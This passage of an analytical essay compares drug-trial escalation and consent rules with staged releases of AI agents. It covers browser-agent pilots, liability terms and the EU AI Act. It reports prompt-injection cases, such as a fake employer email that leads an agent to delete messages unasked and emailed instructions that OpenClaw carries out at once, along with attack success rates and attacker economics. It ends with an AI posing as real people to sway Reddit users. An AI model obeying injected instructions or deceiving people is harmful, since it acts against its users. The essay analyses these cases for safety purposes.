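| 1% | 99.9% | 94% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
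| 10% | 91% | 53% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 49% | 12% | 42% | 93% |
| 50% | 17% | 2% | 11% | 66% |

Under the Rennes rule, a dose that left half the volunteers unable to carry on normally had about a two-in-three chance of being followed by a higher dose, unless somebody used their discretion to stop.

Stopping at the first serious reaction will sometimes halt the trial of a harmless drug because a volunteer has an unrelated illness, but this should be uncommon. Bonate and colleagues cite a review that found 15 serious events among 9,747 healthy volunteers. At that rate, about one in every 110 groups of six volunteers would stop.

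The rules in the table usually miss rare harms, as any small study does. A sentinel is weaker still, since one person has a 90% chance of escaping a harm that affects 10% of people. Bonate and colleagues worry that an uneventful first dose creates false confidence, and they would keep sentinels for riskier drugs, such as those that work in a new way. The European guideline lets a sponsor skip the sentinel if it gives a scientific reason, although they describe the rule as leaving no choice. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the sponsor should have to justify using a sentinel or leaving one out.

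### Who sees the results as they come in

Under a stopping rule, someone also has to decide whether the drug caused a reaction. In Rennes, BIAL and Biotrial made that decision together. Bird, Bailey and colleagues report in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474* that two volunteers on 10 mg a day each had disturbed vision twice. The companies' safety committee judged that the drug was not responsible and went on to 20 mg. D'Autume and Duhamel accepted that these symptoms did not require a halt, but thought they should have led to closer neurological checks.

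The companies had a commercial interest in continuing, and the local ethics committee was fairly close to them too. Biotrial had submitted 55 of the 72 drug trials the committee reviewed between 2013 and 2015, and the committee directed would-be volunteers to the company on its website.

Larger trials often use a data monitoring committee to avoid this problem. During the trial, neither the patients nor the sponsor's team usually knows who is on the drug and who is on a placebo. A separate statistician compares the two groups and shows the results only to the committee, which advises the sponsor. The sponsor decides whether to follow that advice, normally without seeing the results.

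Results are kept secret during the trial partly because a company with money at stake might be tempted to change what the trial measures if it saw disappointing ones. Doctors who heard that the drug was ahead might also stop enrolling patients who could end up on placebo. One reason to fix the committee's thresholds in advance is that early results vary by chance, and researchers who check often enough will eventually see one that makes the drug look effective. If a drug does nothing and they test for a benefit once, at the usual 5% threshold, they will wrongly find one 5% of the time. If they test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first positive result, that rises to about 14%.

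Early trials have weaker protection. Bird and colleagues point out that phase 1 safety committees need no independent members, and suggest that a written charter requiring some might help. They all served on the Royal Statistical Society's working party, so they were partly defending their own earlier advice. The European guideline only asks sponsors to consider including outside experts.

An AI company running a preview of an agent usually holds all the interim results and decides alone whether to expand. Some companies have begun to give outside evaluators a place inside the company, as a later section describes. A data monitoring committee for agents would have the narrower job of reviewing reports of harm during a release and advising on the next step. The committee should see the interim results, but it would not need to keep them from the company, because most previews have no placebo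 group to protect and engineers need to see failures quickly to fix them.

### What a "dose" of an AI agent could be

A company could expand an agent's use in steps. It could let the agent only read email at first, then also draft, send and delete it. It could gradually increase how much the agent may do without approval. It could also start with short tasks, because a mistake early in a long task can affect everything that follows. Finally, it could add users gradually, as one company did with a browser agent that it first gave to 1,000 people (the subject of the next section).

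The number of users fits the comparison with dose least well, because it corresponds to the size of the trial group, which doesn't affect how much of the drug each person receives. If a company widens access and adds permissions in the same week, it can't tell from a rise in complaints which change was responsible. Raising one setting at a time would help, though permissions and autonomy also interact, since permission to delete files is much more dangerous in an agent that doesn't ask first.

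These settings are also harder to increase gradually than a drug dose. There are many possible doses between 20 and 50 mg, but few steps between an agent that can't make payments and one that can, apart from spending limits. A new underlying model can make an agent attempt more ambitious actions under the same permissions. This effectively raises the dose without anyone changing a setting, so the company should treat a major model update as a new step.

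The idea of starting from the smallest expected effect carries over fairly easily to agents. An agent could begin by reading and suggesting, then take actions the user can reverse, and only later take ones nobody can undo. Even reading carries some risk, since an agent that can read private files may leak them. But this order is at least based on what the agent can do to the user, whereas TeGenero based its starting dose on how well animals had tolerated the drug.

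Waiting periods would have to match the time it takes to notice harm. An embarrassing email sent by an agent may draw a complaint within minutes, but if an agent overwrites a figure in a spreadsheet, the owner might not find out until the accounts are due. A company that expands access every week because the previous week brought no complaints could be repeating the London trial's mistake on a longer timescale.

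Companies have a large advantage over drug researchers because they can run far more trials, testing an agent thousands of times on dummy accounts before it touches a real one. But a small first release can still miss a rare harm. Suppose an agent causes serious harm once in every 1,000 tasks and each user gives it 20 tasks a day. If six people use it for a day, there is about an 11% chance that at least one of them will see the harm. With 1,000 users, it would happen about 20 times a day. The 11% figure assumes that tasks are independent, which is doubtful even without a prompt injection attack, because one person may keep giving the agent similar work.

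The European rule of stopping at the first serious reaction would suit an agent's first few dozen users. With a million users, it might keep the agent permanently switched off, so the trigger would have to be a rate, such as a number of unrecoverable deletions per 100,000 tasks. A single event of a new and severe kind could still justify a pause while engineers find the cause. The company would need to define "serious" before launch, because agents have no established equivalent of a hospital admission. It would also have to plan how to stop the agent, because cutting it off halfway through moving someone's files could do more damage than letting it finish.

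## A browser agent's path from 1,000 users to general release

In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 paying subscribers an agent that could operate their web browser. The company widened access in steps to all paying customers by that December, and declared the agent generally available the following August. It published safety test results at three points during the rollout, so outsiders can compare the release with a drug trial in some detail.

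### The pilot

Anthropic's agent is an extension for Google Chrome, first called Claude for Chrome and later Claude in Chrome. It reads the page the user is viewing, clicks links, types and fills in forms. Because it uses the user's own logins, websites cannot easily distinguish its actions from the user's. The participants subscribed to Anthropic's Max plan at $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025).

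In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic asked for volunteers who were comfortable with an agent acting for them and whose set-ups were not "safety-critical or otherwise sensitive". It blocked the agent from financial services, adult content and pirated content, and advised people not to use it on sites with legal or medical information. The agent asked for permission before high-risk actions such as buying something or sharing personal data. Users could also choose an experimental "autonomous mode", which kept only some of these checks.

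Anthropic involved customers because its own staff could not reproduce the range of sites people visit, the requests they make and the malicious content they come across. But it had already tested the agent against prompt injection, using 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one case, an email that appeared to come from an employer asked the recipient to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and the agent deleted them without checking with the user. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added new safeguards and 11.2% afterwards. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields that people cannot see, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic ran all these tests in autonomous mode, so people on the normal settings had some extra protection.

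These percentages describe staged attacks, and a user's risk also depends on how often the agent meets a real one. If one task in 10,000 exposed the agent to an attack, a success rate of 11.2% would mean one hijacking in about 89,000 tasks. But a user targeted with a malicious email might face an 11.2% risk from that single message. The programmer Simon Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. That standard is much stricter than the one medicine applies to drugs, but drugs don't face attackers trying to make them fail.

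### Wider access and harder tests

In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent from research preview to beta and opened it to everyone on the Max plan. It extended the beta to all paid plans on 18 December, according to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, a security analysis of the extension. The agent became generally available on the same plans in August 2026.

Anthropic based the November expansion partly on a new test. An automated attacker tried and combined techniques already known to work, making 100 attempts in each test environment. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the company's newest model at the time. Between 1.9% and 2.4% succeeded against three other models. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

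By general release, a test from the pilot was no longer useful. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in it succeeded against three of the company's newer models running in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent app, even without additional safeguards. Anthropic replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. By then, it also had two main safeguards. "Probes" scan web content for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, and a classifier checks each action and blocks those that don't match the user's request.

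| Published | Attacks | Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Pilot version without the new safeguards | 23.6% |
| | | Pilot version with them | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 alone | 8.0% |
| | | Opus 4.5 with the pilot's safeguards | 7.6% |
| | | Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
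| August 2026 | Professional red-teamers' attacks | Opus 4.5 alone | 17.6% |
| | | Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| | | Opus 5 alone | 3.8% |
| | | Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 with probes and classifier | 0% |
| | | Fable 5 with probes and classifier | 0.3% |

The attacks changed each time, so the table doesn't show a steady fall from 23.6% to zero. Both later tests used Opus 4.5. In November, the improved safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Against the red-teamers' attacks, the best safeguards from the same month stopped about one in twenty. The comparison is rough because Anthropic had also changed its grading method and the model's reasoning settings, but those changes seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. The November safeguards probably worked well against familiar techniques and poorly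 against new ones.

Anthropic opened the beta to many more people when it had results only from the easier test. The stronger attacks may not have existed yet, and there is no public evidence that anyone used them on customers. Still, a low attack success rate is reassuring only if the testers are about as capable as the real attackers, just as TGN1412's large safety factor depended on animals and people responding alike.

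### Compared with the phases of a drug trial

The release resembled a drug trial in several ways. Anthropic started with a small fraction of its customers and tried to leave out those with the most to lose. It cited better test results when it expanded access in November and again when it declared the agent generally available in August. But the initial group of 1,000 was far larger than the 20 to 80 people in a typical phase 1 trial. The exclusions also apparently relied on volunteers to judge their own set-ups, whereas doctors running a drug trial examine people before enrolling them.

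During the pilot, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to get the attack success rates "much closer to zero" before making the agent more widely available, but it did not publish a threshold for expansion. So outsiders can't tell whether 1.4% met the goal, or whether 3% would have met it too. By contrast, cancer researchers using even the crude 3+3 design know before they start which results would stop them from raising the dose.

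The August and November announcements also give no count of the pilot users the agent harmed or the tasks it carried out for them. Anthropic did learn from real use, since its monitoring supplies some of the attacks it now trains its models to resist. But the results it published at each step came from staged attacks, which it could have run without giving the agent to any customers. In a drug trial, by contrast, the decision to go further depends heavily on what happened to the first participants.

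The missing figures would be most useful for ordinary mistakes, such as booking the wrong date or deleting the wrong file when nobody is attacking the agent. A prompt injection test does not cover these mistakes, but a pilot with 1,000 people could measure them fairly well.

Anthropic also decided on each expansion itself. A drug company chooses whether to propose the next phase, but the FDA and an ethics committee can stop it. Anthropic may have had internal thresholds, detailed records of harm and advice from outsiders, but a customer deciding whether to install the extension had no way to check.

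Since the general release, the agent approves its own actions by default if the classifier labels them safe, and users who want to approve actions themselves must change a setting. Every paid plan already had the beta, so eligibility did not change, but removing the beta label may attract new users just as the agent starts to do more without asking.

There is a reasonable case for the new default. During the beta, users could already choose between "ask before acting" and "act without asking", so Anthropic had some experience of the agent working unsupervised. Zenity Labs warned that frequent requests for approval tire people and tempt them to switch the requests off. It also found that approval did not fully constrain the agent. In one trial, the user approved a plan to summarise a page, and the agent also visited Wikipedia, which was not in the plan. A classifier that checks every action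 may well protect people better than a user who clicks "yes" without reading. Anthropic could strengthen this case by publishing how often each method stops a harmful action.

### What 1,000 users without harm would show

Suppose Anthropic had followed all 1,000 pilot users closely and found that the agent had seriously harmed none of them. The 3/*n* calculation used earlier for drug trials, which statisticians call the "rule of three", gives the highest rate of harm that this result would leave plausible. It comes from asking what chance of harm per user, *p*, would leave all *n* users unharmed only 5% of the time:

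(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 1,000 users this is 0.3%. An agent that harmed 0.3% of its users would harm 3,000 in a million, but a pilot of 1,000 would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no harm. To rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 users with no harm to any of them.

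The 0.3% is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review for drug-safety specialists, cautions that the rule can make harms not seen in a trial look more common than they are.

In other respects the rule sets the limit too low. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine studies, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed people. If Anthropic heard about only one serious harm in ten, the true rate could be as high as 3% even if the pilot produced no reports. The pilot had also run for only about three months when Anthropic opened the agent to everyone on the Max plan. If the monthly risk stays constant, a limit of 0.3% over three months becomes about 1.2% over a year.

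The rule also applies to smaller subgroups. If 50 of the pilot users had connected the agent to a company's customer records and no harm had occurred, the true rate of harm in that group could still plausibly be as high as about 6%. The pilot would provide no evidence about people whom Anthropic had asked not to take part. At general release, the company recommended the agent for internal dashboards, older business systems and suppliers' portals. Some people using it there probably have the sensitive set-ups that the pilot tried to exclude.

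The same arithmetic limits what a score of zero in a staged test can show. Anthropic did not publish the number of attacks behind its August 2026 percentages. Fable 5's 0.3% implies at least 286 attacks, because even one success in fewer would round to 0.4% or more. If Opus 5 faced a similar number and none succeeded, the true success rate could still plausibly be 1%. That estimate would apply only to the kinds of attack the red-teamers supplied.

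### Attackers who wait and learn

The rule of three assumes that the chance of harm stays the same as more people join. That is roughly true for many ordinary mistakes, at least until the company changes the model. It is a poor assumption for attacks, because attackers can choose when to start.

Suppose a prompt injection costs $5,000 to develop. One user in a hundred visits the page that contains it, the agent falls for it one time in ten, and the attacker makes $100 from each success. The attacker then makes an average of 10 cents per user, so the attack is profitable only if the agent has more than 50,000 users. In a pilot of 1,000 people nobody would bother, so the rate of harm would be zero and even perfect monitoring would give no warning. With a million users, the attack would harm about 1,000 people and bring in $100,000.

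The numbers are invented, but OpenAI has made a similar point about its own products. When it announced its web browser in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), it warned that its safeguards "will not stop every attack that emerges as AI agents grow in popularity".

The calculation is too simple in at least two ways. An attacker may write one set of instructions that works on several companies' agents, which would expose a small pilot to attacks designed for larger products. Some attackers also need only one valuable victim, such as a finance director. A pilot is therefore somewhat more informative than the example suggests, but the rate still isn't constant.

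Attackers can also keep trying until something works. If the 1.4% success rate from November applied to each attempt, and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure is probably lower, since an agent that ignores one version of an attack is likely to ignore similar versions. But an attacker who finds a version that works can use it on everyone else. Willison's demand for complete reliability therefore has some force, because the average success rate can be low even when one attack nearly always works.

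Antibiotics are perhaps the closest medical parallel. An antibiotic can perform well in trials and then lose its effect as wide use favours resistant bacteria. But resistance usually takes much longer to spread than a text-based attack on an agent, and attackers can also learn about the agent's defences from the company's announcements.

A company can also improve its defences, so the risk may fall after a release. Anthropic adds successful attacks to a library and trains later models to resist them. Staged tests suit this problem better than an uneventful pilot, because the testers make the effort that real attackers might make only once the product is popular. The tests have to continue after general release, with new attacks, because training on known ones may partly explain why attacks stopped succeeding in the old test.

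### Other agents and the record of disclosure

Anthropic published more about its agent than most developers do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with the companies up to the end of 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents that the index's website places at the highest levels of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Tests of the underlying model are a poor substitute because many of the dangers come from the tools and permissions that a company adds to it.

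Browser agents were among the most autonomous products in the Index. Once a user had started a task, Perplexity's browser, Comet, carried it out without asking for approval. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, although Perplexity had published research on preventing prompt injection. They could find no documented way for a user to stop four of the 30 agents while they worked. Only one of those four, Alibaba's phone agent, was a browser product.

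These figures measure disclosure, so a company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would look the same as one that did no tests. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. They also excluded limited pre-releases, so the Index cannot show how many agents started with a small group of users, as Anthropic's did.

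OpenAI gave its agents to large groups much sooner. It first offered an agent called Operator as a research preview, then launched a successor with more tools, ChatGPT agent, on 17 July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), everyone on the Pro plan would get access that day, and Plus and Team subscribers within a few days. The product's release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), show that business and education customers on the larger plans had it by 8 August. OpenAI acknowledged that the extra tools and broader reach made the overall risk higher than Operator's, despite stronger safeguards.

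OpenAI limited Pro subscribers to 400 messages to the agent a month and other subscribers to 40, with the option to buy more. These caps are about as close as any of these releases came to a maximum dose, though they may have had more to do with computing costs than with safety.

OpenAI restricted what the agent in its Atlas browser could do. The browser launched worldwide on Macs on 21 October 2025, and its agent mode was available in preview to all Plus, Pro and Business subscribers from the first day. The agent could not download files, install extensions or open other apps, and it paused on some sensitive sites, such as banks, to make sure the user was watching. Such limits continue to protect users as their number grows, which a small pilot does not. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a similar protection added later to Claude Cowork, a separate browser that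 keeps the user's own tabs and logins out of the agent's reach.

A company can also relax these limits later. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Atlas on 9 August and move its agent features into the ChatGPT desktop app. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that the app's built-in browser can log into accounts and download files. By contrast, a drug company that wanted to raise a dose would need a new study or at least an amendment to the old one.

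### OpenClaw, an agent without a sponsor

All these companies could have started small. The developer Peter Steinberger gave up most of his control over how widely his agent would be used when he released OpenClaw in November 2025. The agent, which manages calendars, summarises email and sends reminders, is open source, so anyone may copy, change and share the code. It also runs on the user's own computer (Johnston and Incera, 2026). According to *Agents Unleashed*, it spread rapidly after a post on the technology forum Hacker News in late January 2026.

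ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, reported soon afterwards that more than 140,000 people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars show interest rather than use. Nobody knows how many people run OpenClaw, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from the reports. ADM+S also found that the agent's default settings left a user's system open to the public. A researcher, Matvey Kukuy, demonstrated the danger by emailing malicious instructions to one copy of the agent, which carried them out immediately.

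In February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to hand the project to an independent foundation, as Willison (2026) reported. That nonprofit foundation was running OpenClaw by the summer, according to Amplifying's *OpenClaw*. The foundation can repair the code, choose safer default settings and publish warnings, but it cannot cap the number of users, exclude people with sensitive systems or force anyone to install a repair. Others can build products on the code without its permission. Within about two weeks of OpenClaw's sudden popularity, the owner of ai.com was advertising a version for people with no technical skills, though Willison found that visitors could only reserve a name.

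Most medical rules on exposure rely on a sponsor that controls the drug's supply, and OpenClaw has no equivalent. The companies that provide its AI models come closest. OpenClaw can run on OpenAI's models, for example, and OpenAI could refuse requests from versions with a known flaw. But users could then switch to a model that runs on their own computers, where no company can refuse their requests.

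## Consent to being tested on: the EU AI Act and the terms of beta agents

The consent form for a drug trial and the terms of service for a preview agent both warn that an unproven product may go wrong. But the consent form must leave the participant's legal rights intact, whereas the terms of service usually limit those of the customer. European law now applies rules like those for drug trials to some AI tests, though probably not to the agents that most people can try.

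### What a drug trial must tell people

The American rules on consent are in *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (1981), published in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations. Researchers must tell every participant that the study is research, what it is for, how long it will last and which procedures are experimental. They must describe the foreseeable risks, the likely benefits, any other treatment that might suit the person better, and how far they will keep records confidential. If the study involves more than minimal risk, they must explain whether compensation or medical treatment is available for injuries. They must also tell participants whom to contact with questions and that they may refuse or leave without penalty.

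When appropriate, researchers must also warn that there may be risks nobody can yet foresee, give the approximate number of participants, and promise to pass on significant new findings that might affect someone's willingness to stay in the study. The participant normally signs and dates a form that the ethics committee has approved, and gets a copy.

The consent form may not contain "exculpatory language", meaning wording that makes participants give up a legal right or releases the sponsor or researchers from liability for negligence. The ban also covers wording that only appears to do this. HHS, the US health department, considers language exculpatory if its general effect is to free a person or organisation from responsibility for negligence or malpractice.

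The rule doesn't require a sponsor to offer compensation, and a consent form may state that no money is available for injuries. But the form may not include an agreement never to sue, so a participant injured by a careless doctor during a trial can still go to court.

### What an agent's customers agree to

OpenAI launched an always-on agent called dots on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. On 2 December the company opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and extended them to Europe. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, it promised that dots would "find ways to help before you ask".

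OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the customer responsible for whatever a dot does or shares on their behalf. The customer must set suitable limits, review the agent's actions and messages, monitor their own accounts, and take payment errors to their bank. The product's main attraction is that it acts before anyone asks, but this is less useful to a person who must check everything it does.

Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), customers are also responsible for all of an agent's actions and should not rely on any action without independently confirming its accuracy. This advice is reasonable for an answer, which a customer can check before using, but less helpful for an email the agent has already sent.

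The table compares the trial rules with Anthropic's terms and with OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

| | US drug trial | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Researchers must describe all foreseeable risks | Output may be wrong; content may be lost or altered | Actions may contain errors or not work as intended |
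| Liability | No release from liability for negligence | "As is"; no indirect damages, including for lost data; total capped at 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | "As is"; no damages, even for negligence; any remaining liability capped at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Disputes | Participants keep all their legal rights | Arbitration, unless the customer opts out within 30 days; no class actions or jury trials | Courts in San Francisco; no arbitration clause; customers waive claims under other jurisdictions' laws |
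| Data | Researchers must explain how far records are confidential | May train models on content unless the customer opts out | The same, but feedback and material flagged for safety review are used even after an opt-out |
| Leaving | At any time, without penalty | Cancel at any time, normally without a refund | Cancel at any time, normally without a refund |
| Changes | When appropriate, participants learn of significant new findings | 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that materially harm the customer | May change the service without notice |

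An ethics committee could not approve either company's terms as a consent form, mainly because of the clauses on liability and disputes. The warnings are also too general. None of the three documents mentions prompt injection, although it is one of the best-known dangers of agents. Before its browser pilot, Anthropic disclosed that 11.2% of staged attacks still succeeded, but in an announcement rather than in its terms. A drug company with a comparable finding would have to explain the risk to each participant.

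Anthropic's terms also require customers to cover its losses from claims that arise out of their use of the service. If an agent's email harmed a stranger who then sued Anthropic, the company could try to make its customer pay. OpenAI requires this only of businesses. Both companies' clauses apply only as far as the law allows, and some places do not let a seller exclude certain kinds of damages.

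Other companies' terms are similar. Loyal Agents (2026), a project on the duties agents should owe their users, compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. It found that all four put the risk of relying on the AI largely on the customer, and that paying for a subscription made no material difference. Google capped its liability at $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever was greater, and xAI at $100 or the fees paid.

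The word "beta" changes little in these contracts. OpenAI provides both its beta and finished services "as is". For beta services, it also withdraws any promise to cover a customer's losses from other people's legal claims, which matters mostly to businesses worried about copyright. A developer who builds on the tools described in OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), released in public beta, therefore has less protection than a customer of a finished product. In medicine, by contrast, people who take an investigational drug get protections that ordinary patients do not.

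### What the liability caps do to a release

Caps on liability also affect how quickly a company can afford to expand. Suppose an agent costs $20 a month and causes 0.3% of its users to lose $5,000 each. If liability is capped at six months of fees, each victim could recover at most $120. If the company released the agent to a million people, and all 3,000 victims claimed and won, it would pay $360,000 with the cap and $15 million without it. A pilot with 1,000 users would cost it only $15,000 in uncapped claims. A company that had to pay in full would therefore have a financial reason to start small and measure the harm before expanding.

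Companies can reasonably defend the caps. Sellers of finished software often use similar clauses, and an AI company can't easily insure against losses when it doesn't know what its customers will connect to an agent. Trial participants also take risks largely to help future patients, whereas a subscriber mostly wants the product.

A narrower rule could bar companies from limiting their liability for their own negligence while an agent is in preview. But a company could escape the rule by dropping the word "preview", so the law would have to define the stage by something harder to change, such as whether the company has published a measured rate of serious harm.

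### Trial rules for AI in Europe

The EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a scheme much closer to a drug trial. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for purposes such as hiring, lending and policing, and AI that helps keep certain regulated products safe. Under Article 60, a company may test such a system on people in real conditions to find out whether it meets the Act's requirements. The test does not legally count as putting the system on the market, as long as the company satisfies a list of conditions. Like the American application to study a new drug, the scheme gives developers an exemption in return for accepting supervision.

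The company must write a testing plan that covers the aims, methods, location, duration and population, and submit it to the national authority. If the authority has not answered within 30 days, the company may go ahead, unless national law requires explicit approval. The company must also register the test in an EU database. A test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The company can extend it by up to another six months if it first notifies the authority and explains why.

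Qualified people must oversee the test, and the authority can inspect it without warning. After a serious incident, the company must report what happened and reduce the danger immediately. If it can't, it must end the test or suspend it until the danger is reduced. It also needs a procedure for promptly recalling the system. A company could not lawfully do what the researchers in Rennes did when they carried on unchanged after a serious incident and gave seven volunteers a sixth dose.

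The rules are looser than those for drug trials in some ways. Article 60 sets no maximum number of participants and does not require testers to start with small groups. It keeps any ethical review that other laws require, but does not itself require an independent committee to approve the test.

The rules on consent are also less demanding. Under *Article 61* of the EU AI Act, people must agree freely before they take part and must receive a copy of the dated record of their consent. The company must explain the test's aims, conditions and expected length, and the right to refuse or to leave without giving a reason. The required disclosures include "possible inconvenience" but not the foreseeable risks that the American rules require, and they omit alternatives and compensation. The Act does keep the company liable under ordinary law for any damage the test causes. Police tests do not require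 consent if they could not work when people knew about them, provided that they do not affect those people negatively.

The European Commission's *Recital 141* also separates consent to a test from consent to the use of personal data. A customer who lets a company train models on their conversations has therefore not agreed to be a test subject.

For agents, the most useful condition in Article 60 may be that people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Under such a rule, a preview agent could draft a payment or move a file to the recycle bin, but it could not make an irreversible payment or permanently delete the file. A strict reading would also stop it from sending email, which might make many agents useless. A regulator could instead allow irreversible actions only when the user approves each one.

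### The 2026 extension and the missing public record

Article 60 originally covered only the uses on the Act's high-risk list. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, extended it to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. The Act's new *Article 60a* lets member states allow tests of AI in another group of products, including cars and aircraft. The extension has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* (2026).

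Article 60a is stricter than Article 60 about permission, since the company and the authority must agree on a testing plan and the authority's silence does not count as approval. It keeps most of Article 60's other conditions but omits the one on reversing decisions, perhaps because lawmakers recognized that a car's decision to brake cannot be reversed.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has registered a test. Under Article 71 of the Act, only the authorities and the European Commission can see the entries in the EU database unless the company agrees to make them public, so there is no complete public count. In the United States, the consent form for many drug trials must tell participants that a description of the trial will appear on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov. Participants can look up the trial, and researchers can notice when a sponsor never reports its results.

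### Why a public beta usually falls outside

Article 60 applies only before a system goes on the market, which the Act defines as first making it available in the EU. A developer can count as a provider whether it charges for the system or gives it away. So an agent is probably on the market even if its developer calls it a beta or offers it free. When OpenAI opened dots to European subscribers, it was supplying a product, even if it might also learn from their use. A closed pilot with a few unpaid volunteers would be harder to classify.

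An agent must also be high-risk to come under Article 60, and most general-purpose agents probably are not. Whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. An agent sold to rank job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one sold for everyday tasks might not, even if some customers use it to rank applicants.

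Companies can use their terms to influence whether an agent counts as high-risk. Outside Europe, OpenAI forbids customers to use output about a person for decisions that could have a legal or material effect on that person, such as those about credit, education or employment. These areas are also on the EU's high-risk list. A similar ban in a company's European terms would protect people if customers obeyed it. It would also help the company argue that its agent has no high-risk purpose.

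A high-risk agent already on public sale would instead have to meet the Act's requirements for finished products. But the Digital Omnibus postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law firm Orrick notes in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that stand-alone systems already on the market by their deadline will generally be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

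This delay gives companies little reason to use the testing scheme for stand-alone systems. Until December 2027, the maker of a new hiring tool can sell it without submitting a test plan, collecting dated consents or finishing a test within a year. Data protection and other laws apply either way. Some companies may still want a regulator's early view of their system, but more will probably use the scheme once selling an untested system becomes illegal. Medical devices are different because they already need clearance under their own rules.

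The European Commission's AI Office now oversees systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including public betas, and Orrick reports that it can inspect them remotely or on site. The office could therefore supervise trials of agents such as dots, but no EU rule requires the company to run a trial or ask for consent to one.

### Whether a public release is research

American rules on human research do not fill this gap. The consent requirements for drug trials, set out in the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1980), apply to clinical investigations that the FDA regulates. The separate Common Rule covers research that federal agencies carry out or fund. A company that tests its own agent with its own money generally falls outside both. The Common Rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and the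 company could argue that it is only trying to improve its product.

Even where the FDA's rules apply, consent isn't always required. Under a change published in December 2023, an ethics committee may waive it for a minimal-risk study if researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver and the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare. If such rules covered software, the committee, rather than the company, would decide whether to waive consent. A comparison of two screen layouts might qualify, but the case for waiving consent would be much weaker for a test of an agent with access to someone's bank account.

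Mollen complains that AI companies run real-world tests without the review expected of scientists. One reason research participants need special protection is that they take risks partly for other people's benefit. The first users of an agent do the same if the company watches what happens to them before deciding whether to offer the agent to everyone else. They get a useful product, but this doesn't distinguish them from the many patients in drug trials who hope to benefit from the drug.

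The usual reply is that ordinary use of a product is not an experiment. The first buyers of a new car reveal faults that the factory missed, but nobody calls them research subjects. They chose the car, and the maker did not assign it to them to compare them with another group. If learning from customers counted as research, ethics committees might have to review every software update.

This reply is persuasive for finished products, but less so when a company restricts access in order to learn. Anthropic said it ran its browser pilot partly to learn from real use. OpenAI's terms are more ambiguous because they offer beta services for "testing and evaluation" without specifying whether the customer or the company does the testing.

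Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on Reddit users without telling them they were in a study. They used it to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The accounts posed as real people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers had an AI model guess details such as the reader's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. An ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers told the moderators only afterwards. When the moderators made the study public in April 2025, it caused an outcry, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

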